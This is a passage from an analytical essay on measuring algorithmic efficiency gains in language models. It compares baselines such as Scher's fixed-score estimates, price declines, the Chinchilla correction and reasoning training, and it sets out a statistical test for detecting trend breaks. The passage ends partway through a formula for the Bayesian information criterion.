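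At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. That finding relies on rough estimates of the largest models' training compute. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4e27 FLOP, using figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for Mistral Large, that training run would have cost around 7 billion euros, whereas Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth as much compute, better methods would explain more of its score. Compute remained the largest factor when the researchers removed all the models with LifeArchitect.ai estimates, but this also removed most of the leading companies' largest models.

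### The sixtyfold estimate

Scher applied the fixed-score method to Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of each line gives the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach that score.

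The savings range from 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at 45, with a median of 16-fold. The headline figure of 57-fold is a weighted average of the slopes. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above.

Leaving out the threshold of 45 changes that average substantially, to about 25-fold with the same weights. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. The line remains very steep without Grok 3, but the series covers only seven months, so small differences between a few models can produce a huge yearly rate.

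As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes 7.8e24 FLOP, or 8.6e24 with the 10% Scher added for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later and performed better in its reasoning mode. It took around 7.8e23 FLOP, an elevenfold saving. If the compute needed for a given performance falls 57-fold a year, a saving of that size should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend.

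This support is weaker than it seems. Scher chose the two models partly because both were close to the record for efficiency when they came out, and models near the record tend to fit a trend drawn through record-setters. The newer model also reasons at length before answering. It generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. Training compute fell elevenfold while the cost of answering rose by about the same factor. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, though, because the two base models, before reasoning training, also performed about equally well.

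Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first objected in the comments that the high rate was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. But Shah still saw the spread of results as a sign that the method was unreliable. Shah also thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models benefit more from contamination, inference compute and training aimed at benchmarks.

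Scher also notes that the method favours models whose compute estimates are too low, because it keeps only the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each score. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because of errors in the figures for a couple of models. Scher adds that the data lack early, weak models. GPT-4 scores 21.5, yet it is the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but the dataset has no compute estimate for it. Starting the series for the lower scores with GPT-4 exaggerates how much the required compute fell afterwards.

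Missing compute estimates for proprietary models cause a similar problem at higher scores. If OpenAI's o1 had been included, it would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, and that series would have been less steep.

Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold, and Scher does not treat 57-fold as a forecast. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress and predicted a saving of about 13-fold over the following year for one particular score. The median of 16-fold is therefore a better baseline for catch-up progress than the headline figure, provided the result being examined also includes distilled and reasoning models.

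### Prices instead of operations

Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the price of running a finished model. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

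Prices can fall because methods improve, hardware gets cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. To limit the effect of profits, the researchers looked separately at open models, which any provider can run, so competition should keep prices near cost. Those prices fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year on the two benchmarks. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and multiplying by 0.7 to remove that effect leaves declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year. The 90% intervals for these figures run from about 1.4 to 8.

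This is a poor baseline for training efficiency, even though it is close to the 2.8-fold estimate from pretraining loss. As with capability density, a company can lower its prices by training a smaller model for longer, even if that takes more training compute. The rate also varies with the level of performance. Without the adjustments for hardware and profits, prices on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

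Amodei's fourfold figure also concerns cost, but the cost of training. Amodei applied it to DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model came close to leading US models on some tasks at a much lower reported training cost. Amodei reasoned that, at fourfold a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then cost three to four times less to train. DeepSeek-V3 was weaker than those models, and Amodei put the gap at about a factor of two in compute, so an eightfold lower cost would have been "totally normal".

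Whether a saving counts as a major improvement depends on the ordinary rate assumed. Amodei's essay also cites the rate of about 1.7-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. At that rate, a year of progress and the same allowance for weaker performance would account for only a 3.4-fold saving. An eightfold saving would be more than twice that.

### Better data or better algorithms

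All these baselines combine improvements in training data with improvements in the models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with combinations of recipe and text, at several compute budgets up to 1e19 FLOP.

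The researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the models had trained on different kinds of text and comparing their losses would have been unfair. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and changing the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data helped by about the same amount whichever recipe they used. Adding together separate effects for the data and the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

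If the gains simply multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data account for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, so calling the whole residual "algorithmic" is misleading, at least for models of this size. A sudden rise in A could come from a better way of filtering web pages, which would have different consequences from a new architecture. Competitors can copy a published architecture in their next training run, but they may have to buy or build an equivalent dataset.

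The split also provides a baseline for claims about model design alone. Recipes improved by only about 1.24-fold a year in this experiment, so a developer who doubles efficiency with a new architecture on the same data has matched around three years of ordinary progress in recipes. The same doubling would be unremarkable if it came from all sources together.

Patel and Han warn against applying their split directly to large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully selected text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean repeating the same data many times, which can do more harm than including some poorer text. The experiment may also understate the gains from work on model design, because much of that work makes very large training runs possible, and a method that prevents a run from failing on 100,000 chips saves no compute in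 a test at 1e19 FLOP.

The 1.9-fold rate excludes the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer. It also excludes gains from reinforcement learning, because the experiment covered only pretraining.

### Is there one steady exponential?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, gives a different explanation for each of three similar baselines: the halving time of 8 months from the loss data, Amodei's fourfold annual rate (a halving time of 6 months) and the threefold annual rate from prices (about 7½ months). It argues that they are not independent measurements of the same trend.

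The explanation for the loss data is that a few old advances became more valuable as training runs grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured this dependence on scale. On this explanation, the trend would continue only while training runs kept growing. The essay attributes the fall in prices mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, small models trained on their outputs improve too, so a cheap model can reach a score that used to require an expensive one.

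The essay suggests that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company achieves 60% utilisation on its chips. When it buys more, the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, which increases the useful output of the new chips by half, and the company may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who calculates training compute from the new chips at 60% utilisation has already counted this gain, so multiplying that compute by 1.5 would count it again.

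The essay's author guesses that, excluding the Transformer and well-chosen settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He or she claims no expertise and no experience of training language models, but Patel and Han later measured a 3.7-fold gain from recipes for 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with the guess.

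The criticism of Amodei is less convincing. It takes his figure to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, but he wrote that progress had probably sped up since the 1.7-fold estimate, and offered fourfold as the rate "today". If the annual rate rose steadily from 1.7-fold to fourfold over seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold. Some of that could come from better data, which the essay puts in a separate category.

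As a rough test, the essay uses nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment.

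GPT-2's abilities have therefore become cheaper much more slowly than those of recent models in Scher's data. Prices for low and high scores on GPQA Diamond show the same contrast. Efficiency may improve fastest soon after a model first reaches a capability, when a lot of waste remains and developers have a strong reason to remove it. If so, a single yearly rate can't describe both old and new capabilities.

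### Choosing a baseline

A baseline should match the result under examination in three respects:

- **Definition.** Compare frontier progress with frontier progress, and training compute with training compute. If the result includes distilled models, the baseline should too.
- **Scale.** Use models with similar amounts of training compute. The rate of 1.9-fold from runs of up to 1e19 FLOP says little about a run a million times larger.
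- **Type of benchmark.** Judge a gain in loss against a trend in loss, and a gain on an index against a trend on the same index. Specialised fields may need their own baselines. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues estimated a shared gain of 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

The baseline period should also end before the result being compared with it. For results from 2026, it should probably end before late 2025, when some analysts suspect that progress sped up. Otherwise, the ordinary rate would include part of any acceleration.

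Suppose a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP, and the model sets a record on a capability index. The best methods of two years earlier would have needed 3.5e26 FLOP to reach the same score, so A has grown 35-fold in two years.

| Baseline rate | Expected gain over two years | Actual gain divided by expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 3.9 |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 0.97 |
| 16-fold | 256-fold | 0.14 |

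The model looks like a breakthrough on the threefold baseline, where it is almost four times as efficient as expected, but it is an ordinary result on the sixfold baseline. On the 16-fold baseline, progress would even appear to have slowed sharply. The range of two- to sixfold that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites does not settle whether the model is a breakthrough, because it includes both the threefold and sixfold baselines.

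The choice of baseline matters less over short periods. Over three months, the threefold and sixfold baselines predict gains of 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold, a difference much smaller than the usual error in a compute estimate. Over two years, their predictions differ by a factor of four.

The sixfold baseline is the right one in this example because it also comes from record-setting models on a capability index, so the analyst should not report a breakthrough. If the 35-fold gain had been in the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss, the 2.8-fold baseline would be the closest match. The expected gain would then be about 8-fold, and the result would deserve a closer look.

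## How past algorithmic advances looked on the measure

Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds algorithmic improvements equivalent to using about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes finds twofold improvements, and occasionally finds tenfold ones. Even with good estimates of two models' training compute, the ratio between them can be wrong by almost a factor of five, so an outsider comparing the models could reliably detect only a tenfold improvement.

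### From LSTMs to the Transformer

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on the others, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel.

On translation, the Transformer's efficiency gain was visible immediately. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) revisits the figures in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The smaller Transformer took 3.3e18 FLOP to train and did at least as well as an older system that had taken 7.7e19, or 23 times as much. The larger one took 2.3e19 FLOP and performed about as well as a system that had taken 1.2e21, or 52 times as much. That system was an ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately trained models, so a single older model would have taken less compute.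 Even so, a gain of 20- to 50-fold is far more than a year of ordinary progress. Anyone could have calculated the gain in 2017 from the paper alone, but not how much it would grow in larger models.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain the trend that Ho and colleagues found in pretraining loss, which implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. The researchers began with ablations, which measure a component's contribution by removing or replacing it. They swapped older components, one at a time, into a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

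| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, an optimisation procedure | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.87-fold (1.67-fold in a later revision) |
| Rescaling a layer's inputs | Rescaling its outputs | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

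The gains overlap. Reverting four design choices together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.4 if their effects multiplied, but the actual reduction was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

The whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer raised compute efficiency 6.3-fold at the same loss, or 7.9-fold in the revised paper. The researchers also included estimates from other studies: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the 6.3-fold gain gives about 60-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

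Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from the results, and fitted a power law to the best ones at 1e16 FLOP and above. A Transformer without the post-2017 improvements had almost the same slope as a modern one. The LSTM's curve was clearly shallower, so the Transformer's lead widened with compute.

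Extending the curves gives a lead of about 91-fold at the compute typical of 2017 and 725-fold at 1.3e22 FLOP, the scale the paper uses for 2023. The researchers multiplied the 725-fold lead by 3.7 for a better balance of parameters and data, and by 2.6 for improvements that help equally at every scale. The total gain is about 6,930-fold, roughly a third of the 22,000-fold they set out to explain. On a logarithmic scale, 89% of this total comes from the 725-fold and 3.7-fold gains, which depend on compute.

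These totals are fragile because the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, and the final figure extrapolates the curves to 13,000 times that compute. The revised paper lowers the Transformer's lead from 725-fold to 352-fold and the total to about 3,360-fold. The totals also depend on the choice of 1.3e22 FLOP as the endpoint, which comes from a trend through notable models. GPT-4 used around 1,600 times as much compute, and at that scale the original curves would imply a total more than ten times larger, well above 22,000-fold.

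The finding that Transformers' lead over LSTMs grows with scale is more secure. Earlier work on speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers. The main doubt is that the LSTMs may not have been fully tuned. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and the researchers accept that better settings might narrow the gap further.

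Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for progress at constant compute. The original paper estimates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. With compute held at 1e18 FLOP, Forethought estimates a 155-fold gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer, while the original paper's discussion mentions only a 20-fold gain at that scale. Forethought's figures imply that efficiency doubled every 13 months at constant compute, compared with every 7 months as training runs grew.

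### A method that gains nothing at first

Suppose an old method scores 40 points at 1e18 FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A new method also scores 40 at 1e18, but gains 11.67 points per tenfold increase. Its efficiency multiplier relative to the old method is

A = (C / 1e18)^(1/6)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score | Compute the old method needs to match | A |
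|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 10 | 5 | 3.2e14 | 0.32 |
| 1e18 | 40 | 40 | 1e18 | 1 |
| 1e20 | 60 | 63.3 | 2.2e20 | 2.2 |
| 1e22 | 80 | 86.7 | 4.6e22 | 4.6 |
| 1e24 | 100 | 110 | 1e25 | 10 |

A researcher testing the new method would reject it at 1e15 FLOP and see no reason to switch at 1e18. At 1e20, its lead is 3.3 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise on a single benchmark.

What an outsider sees depends on when developers adopt the method. If they adopt it at 1e18 FLOP and then make their training runs five times larger each year, A rises by 31% a year for eight and a half years, without a jump. This looks like steady research progress even if nobody discovers anything after the first year. If developers adopt the method only when their runs have reached 1e24 FLOP, A jumps tenfold in one release.

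This is also why the measured rate depends on the reference algorithm. Efficiency improves by 31% a year relative to the old method, but not at all relative to the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the same calculation for a series of modern Transformers that differ only in compute, and gets 63% a year relative to an LSTM and 0% relative to a plain Transformer. On a logarithmic scale, 63% a year is almost half of the 2.8-fold annual rate from the loss data.

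A change in how fast compute grows can therefore look like a change in the pace of research. If the training runs in the example grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, A would rise by 47% a year instead of 31%, without any new ideas. An analyst who kept the old method as the reference would report that algorithmic progress had accelerated.

Historical data may not reveal the problem. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the slope of the scaling law could differ between designs or change over time. These versions predicted models left out of the fit almost as well as the one they chose, in which efficiency grows over time.

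The 0% figure is also weak because it assumes that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP. Although these estimates differ, both studies found that the gain grows with compute. If so, the modern series' advantage over a plain Transformer would also grow with the size of its training runs.

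### Advances that help at any scale

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort advances into those that help at any scale and those that need large compute. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, adding one technique at a time. They measured the gain from each technique as the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the modified model's best loss.

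| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at fewer tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two techniques are harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one, as the researchers expected of methods that need scale. But the supposedly scale-independent techniques helped much less in the larger model, which was roughly twice the size, and their combined gain almost halved. The experiment used only two model sizes and short training runs, so it can't show whether that decline continues.

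The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model, so by the researchers' definition its gain should be at least 1, but the published figure is 0.96. That figure may therefore understate how much the technique improved with scale.

FlashAttention was a real advance, but it barely changed compute-normalised performance. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by moving data around the chip more efficiently. The number of operations stayed about the same, so A barely changed.

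Methods that look good in small tests can also fail at larger scale. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, the best version of one design was about 1.34 times as efficient as a standard model near 1e20 FLOP. Another version, in which only the middle section grew with the model, became less efficient than the standard model at the largest compute budgets tested.

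Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to advances that need scale. Josephson, who worked on the experiments with Sanderson, infers that companies with a lot of compute have an advantage in finding them. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs are near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, enough to show that a method improves with scale. If that is right, the company would learn of a major advance well before outsiders, who would first see it in a finished model.

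### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. According to Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2-fold each for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced part of the earlier mistake to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made models trained on less text look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to the run.

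To test the new rule, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, about 5.8e23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The comparison was unusually clear to outsiders because both models' sizes and token counts were public. Their compute was equal, so extra compute couldn't explain the difference. Ho and colleagues calculate that the new rule reduced the compute needed for a given loss two- to fourfold at the scale of the leading models, which is only about a year of ordinary progress on their own baseline. A gain of that size would have been easy to miss when comparing models from different companies whose compute was uncertain.

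The correction was also more valuable at larger scales, because the old rule's error grew with compute. If the two rules agree at some level of compute, then at a thousand times that level the old rule gives a model 166 times as large with 5.8 times as much text, while the new rule increases both 32-fold. The old rule's model is then five times as large as the new rule's and is trained on less than a fifth as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3e22 FLOP and a nearly tenfold gain at 2e23 FLOP.

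Developers no longer closely follow Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Chinchilla's ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Exceeding the ratio lowers A, so a developer that starts to care more about running costs can appear to have become less efficient at training.

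### Reasoning training

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the result was about ninefold. Across several benchmarks and some of Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold, with a central value of about tenfold.

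Part of that gain came from thinking for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could compare both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 was the same model with added reasoning training. The reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, each would account for about a threefold gain out of a tenfold total.

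Even that threefold gain may be slightly inflated, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. With inference compute held equal, reasoning training might therefore be worth no more than a year of ordinary progress. But that comparison leaves out part of the advance, so the fairest summary is a threefold to tenfold jump, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and science. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

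Some researchers would reject the conversion altogether. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts reasoning training among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Epoch AI acknowledges the related problem that there may not be enough text for the hypothetical pretraining run at the largest multipliers. In that case, a high A still measures how far the scores rose, but not how much compute anyone could have saved.

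The new models' high scores were obvious on release, but Epoch AI did not publish this estimate of what they were worth until almost a year later. The change also appears in longer trends. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. The index's break comes five months before the release of o1-preview, so a fitted date can be months away from the event behind it.

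Forethought suspects that the gain from reasoning training also depends on scale. Reinforcement learning only works if the model already succeeds at some tasks, and small models seem to level off earlier. But nobody has measured how the multiplier changes with compute, so the tenfold estimate may not hold for much larger models.

### DeepSeek as a disputed alarm

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At around $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $6 million. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100, and Sanderson and colleagues judge its performance similar to DeepSeek-V3's or worse.

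In January 2025, DeepSeek caused alarm by releasing R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described "hysteria" in the industry and the financial markets. A popular interpretation was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost US companies billions.

Amodei answered that this compared one training run with whole companies' spending. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, and used most of its resources for research and other models. He argued that V3 should be compared with a single run, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the fourfold yearly improvement he assumed, V3's cost was on trend at best.

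Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, so any check is rough. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost five times as much as V3. Amodei thought V3's weaker performance was equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold. He also put V3 level with US models that were seven to ten months older. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the expected gain over that time is 2.2- to 3.2-fold, so V3 would be an ordinary result. If Sonnet cost $80 million, the gain would be 6.7-fold, at least twice what was expected.

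Amodei had an interest in the answer, since he ran a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips. Still, his comparison is better than one with Llama 3.1 405B, which has a reputation for inefficiency. The elevenfold saving reflects Llama's efficiency as much as DeepSeek's. Chip-hours are also only a rough substitute for FLOP, since V3's training used faster, less precise arithmetic for some calculations.

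According to Epoch AI, V3 also learned partly from an early version of R1 built on an older DeepSeek model. Its chip-hours may not fully reflect this help. V3 may still have contained real advances, and Amodei praised its engineering, especially its more efficient use of memory and its mixture of experts.

He thought people had reacted to the wrong model. V3 contained the real innovation, whereas R1 mostly reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1, and adding reasoning training to V3 was probably cheap. He suspected R1 attracted so much attention because it was the first model to show users its chain of reasoning. The figures needed to judge DeepSeek's efficiency had been public since V3's release, a month before R1's.

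## Testing whether new results break the trend

Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 against an improvement rate of fourfold a year, but his essay appeared only after the alarm had begun, when he already knew the result he was testing. Readers can't tell whether he would have chosen the same rate beforehand. A test is more convincing if the analyst sets its terms first. It has five steps:

1. Before the new results arrive, write down the reference trend, the usual scatter of models around it, and how large a departure will count as an alarm.
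2. Calculate each new model's efficiency multiplier A and take its base-10 logarithm, which turns steady yearly multiplication into a straight line.
3. Subtract the value that the trend predicts for the model's release date. The remainder is the model's surplus.
4. Compare the surplus with the usual scatter, first for single models and then for the average of several.
5. Once enough new models have come out, fit the whole series with and without a break and compare the fits.

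### A trend fixed in advance

Epoch AI has published a trend of this kind for its capability index, based on data from 1 September 2026. It fitted a line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and used it to predict the next record-setter's score. The line rises by 14 points a year. For 12 November 2026, the predicted score is 168, with a 90% range from about 164.5 to 174. If the trend hasn't changed, the next record-setter has about a 5% chance of scoring above that range, which would put it about five months or more ahead of the trend.

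The range allows for uncertainty about the trend line as well as scatter around it. Epoch AI refitted the trend on 500 resampled versions of the index and combined the predictions. The range widens from 8 points in June 2026, where the data end, to 10 points by January 2027, so an old trend makes a weaker test. But if an analyst keeps updating the trend with the newest models, it may come to include the change they are trying to detect.

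Epoch AI's line predicts capability at a given date without adjusting for compute. Testing for an algorithmic advance requires the same kind of line and range for A.

### An illustrative example

Suppose efficiency normally improves sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of models would then be within a factor of 2.5 of the prediction.

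That scatter is realistic only with good data. Epoch AI's "confident" grade means that a compute estimate is within a factor of three either way. That uncertainty alone contributes a standard deviation of about 0.29, which leaves 0.28 for errors in the scores and real differences between companies' methods. With estimates graded "likely", the total scatter would be about 0.67.

The analyst sets the alarm at two standard deviations. To trigger it, a single model must have a surplus of 0.8, which means it is 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as efficient as the trend predicts. The average surplus of n independent models has a standard deviation of 0.4/√n. For four models this is 0.2, so their average surplus has to reach only 0.4, or 2.5 times the predicted efficiency.

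Four companies then release one model each:

| Model | Months after the trend ends | A predicted | A measured | Measured / predicted | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1.57 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| X | 6 | 2.45 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Y | 9 | 3.83 | 19 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| Z | 12 | 6.0 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

No single model exceeds the alarm threshold on its own, but the four models' average surplus is 0.44, or 2.8-fold, which is just above the threshold for a group of four. The analyst should therefore report a possible break.

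The test can reliably detect only gains larger than these thresholds. If a model's true surplus is exactly 0.8, random scatter will push the measured value below the threshold half the time. For about an 84% chance of detection, the true surplus has to be one standard deviation higher, which means a 16-fold jump for one model or a fourfold jump shared by four models. The change in scaling rules that produced Chinchilla gave a two- to fourfold gain, so a test on one model would probably have missed it. Reasoning training gave a three- to tenfold gain, which such a test might or might not have detected.

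Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more advances. Even at two standard deviations, ordinary scatter puts about 2.3% of models above the threshold, so an analyst who tests 20 models a year has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm even if the trend hasn't changed. A single alarm is a reason to recheck the model's score and compute, and to look at the next few releases.

### Errors that do not average out

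The 2.5-fold threshold assumes that the four models' errors are independent. They would not be if all four models came from one laboratory and an outsider estimated their compute from the laboratory's chips. If the laboratory had switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic without disclosing it, its chips may have done twice as many operations as the outsider assumed. All four compute estimates would then be half the true figure, and all four values of A would be twice as high as they should be. A fifth model from the same laboratory would have the same error.

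The standard deviation of the average is

√(s_shared² + s_own²/n)

where s_shared is the error that the models have in common and s_own is the part that differs between them. If the total scatter of 0.4 consists of a shared error of 0.30 and a separate error of 0.26, the average of four models has a standard deviation of 0.33. The surplus must then reach 4.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Even with a hundred models, the threshold would never fall below fourfold.

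A constant error in compute estimates cancels out if the reference trend comes from the same laboratory's older models. The dangerous errors begin with the new generation, for example because the laboratory has changed its chips, done much more reinforcement learning or started training on text from a larger model. These changes also tend to accompany big improvements in scores. Remedies include using models from several companies and estimating one model's compute by a second method, such as counting operations instead of chip time.

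An error in the reference trend is also shared by all the models, even when they come from different companies. If the ordinary rate in the example is tenfold a year instead of sixfold, every surplus is too large by an amount that grows with the time since the trend ended. The models were released an average of seven and a half months after that point, so the average correction is 0.14. This reduces the group's surplus from 0.44 to 0.30, which corresponds to about twofold and is no longer enough to raise the alarm.

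### Fitting the series with and without a break

A surplus doesn't show whether progress has taken a single step or become faster. With enough models, the analyst can fit two descriptions of the whole series. The simpler one is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is log A and t is time. The other adds a break at time τ:

y = a + bt + c + d(t − τ), for models released after τ

The constant c is the size of a sudden step, and d is the change in the yearly rate. A common version, the two-segment fit, sets c to zero, so the lines meet at the break. It can represent only a change of rate, so it fits a step as a steeper slope.

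The version with a break always fits the existing data at least as well, because it has more constants to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

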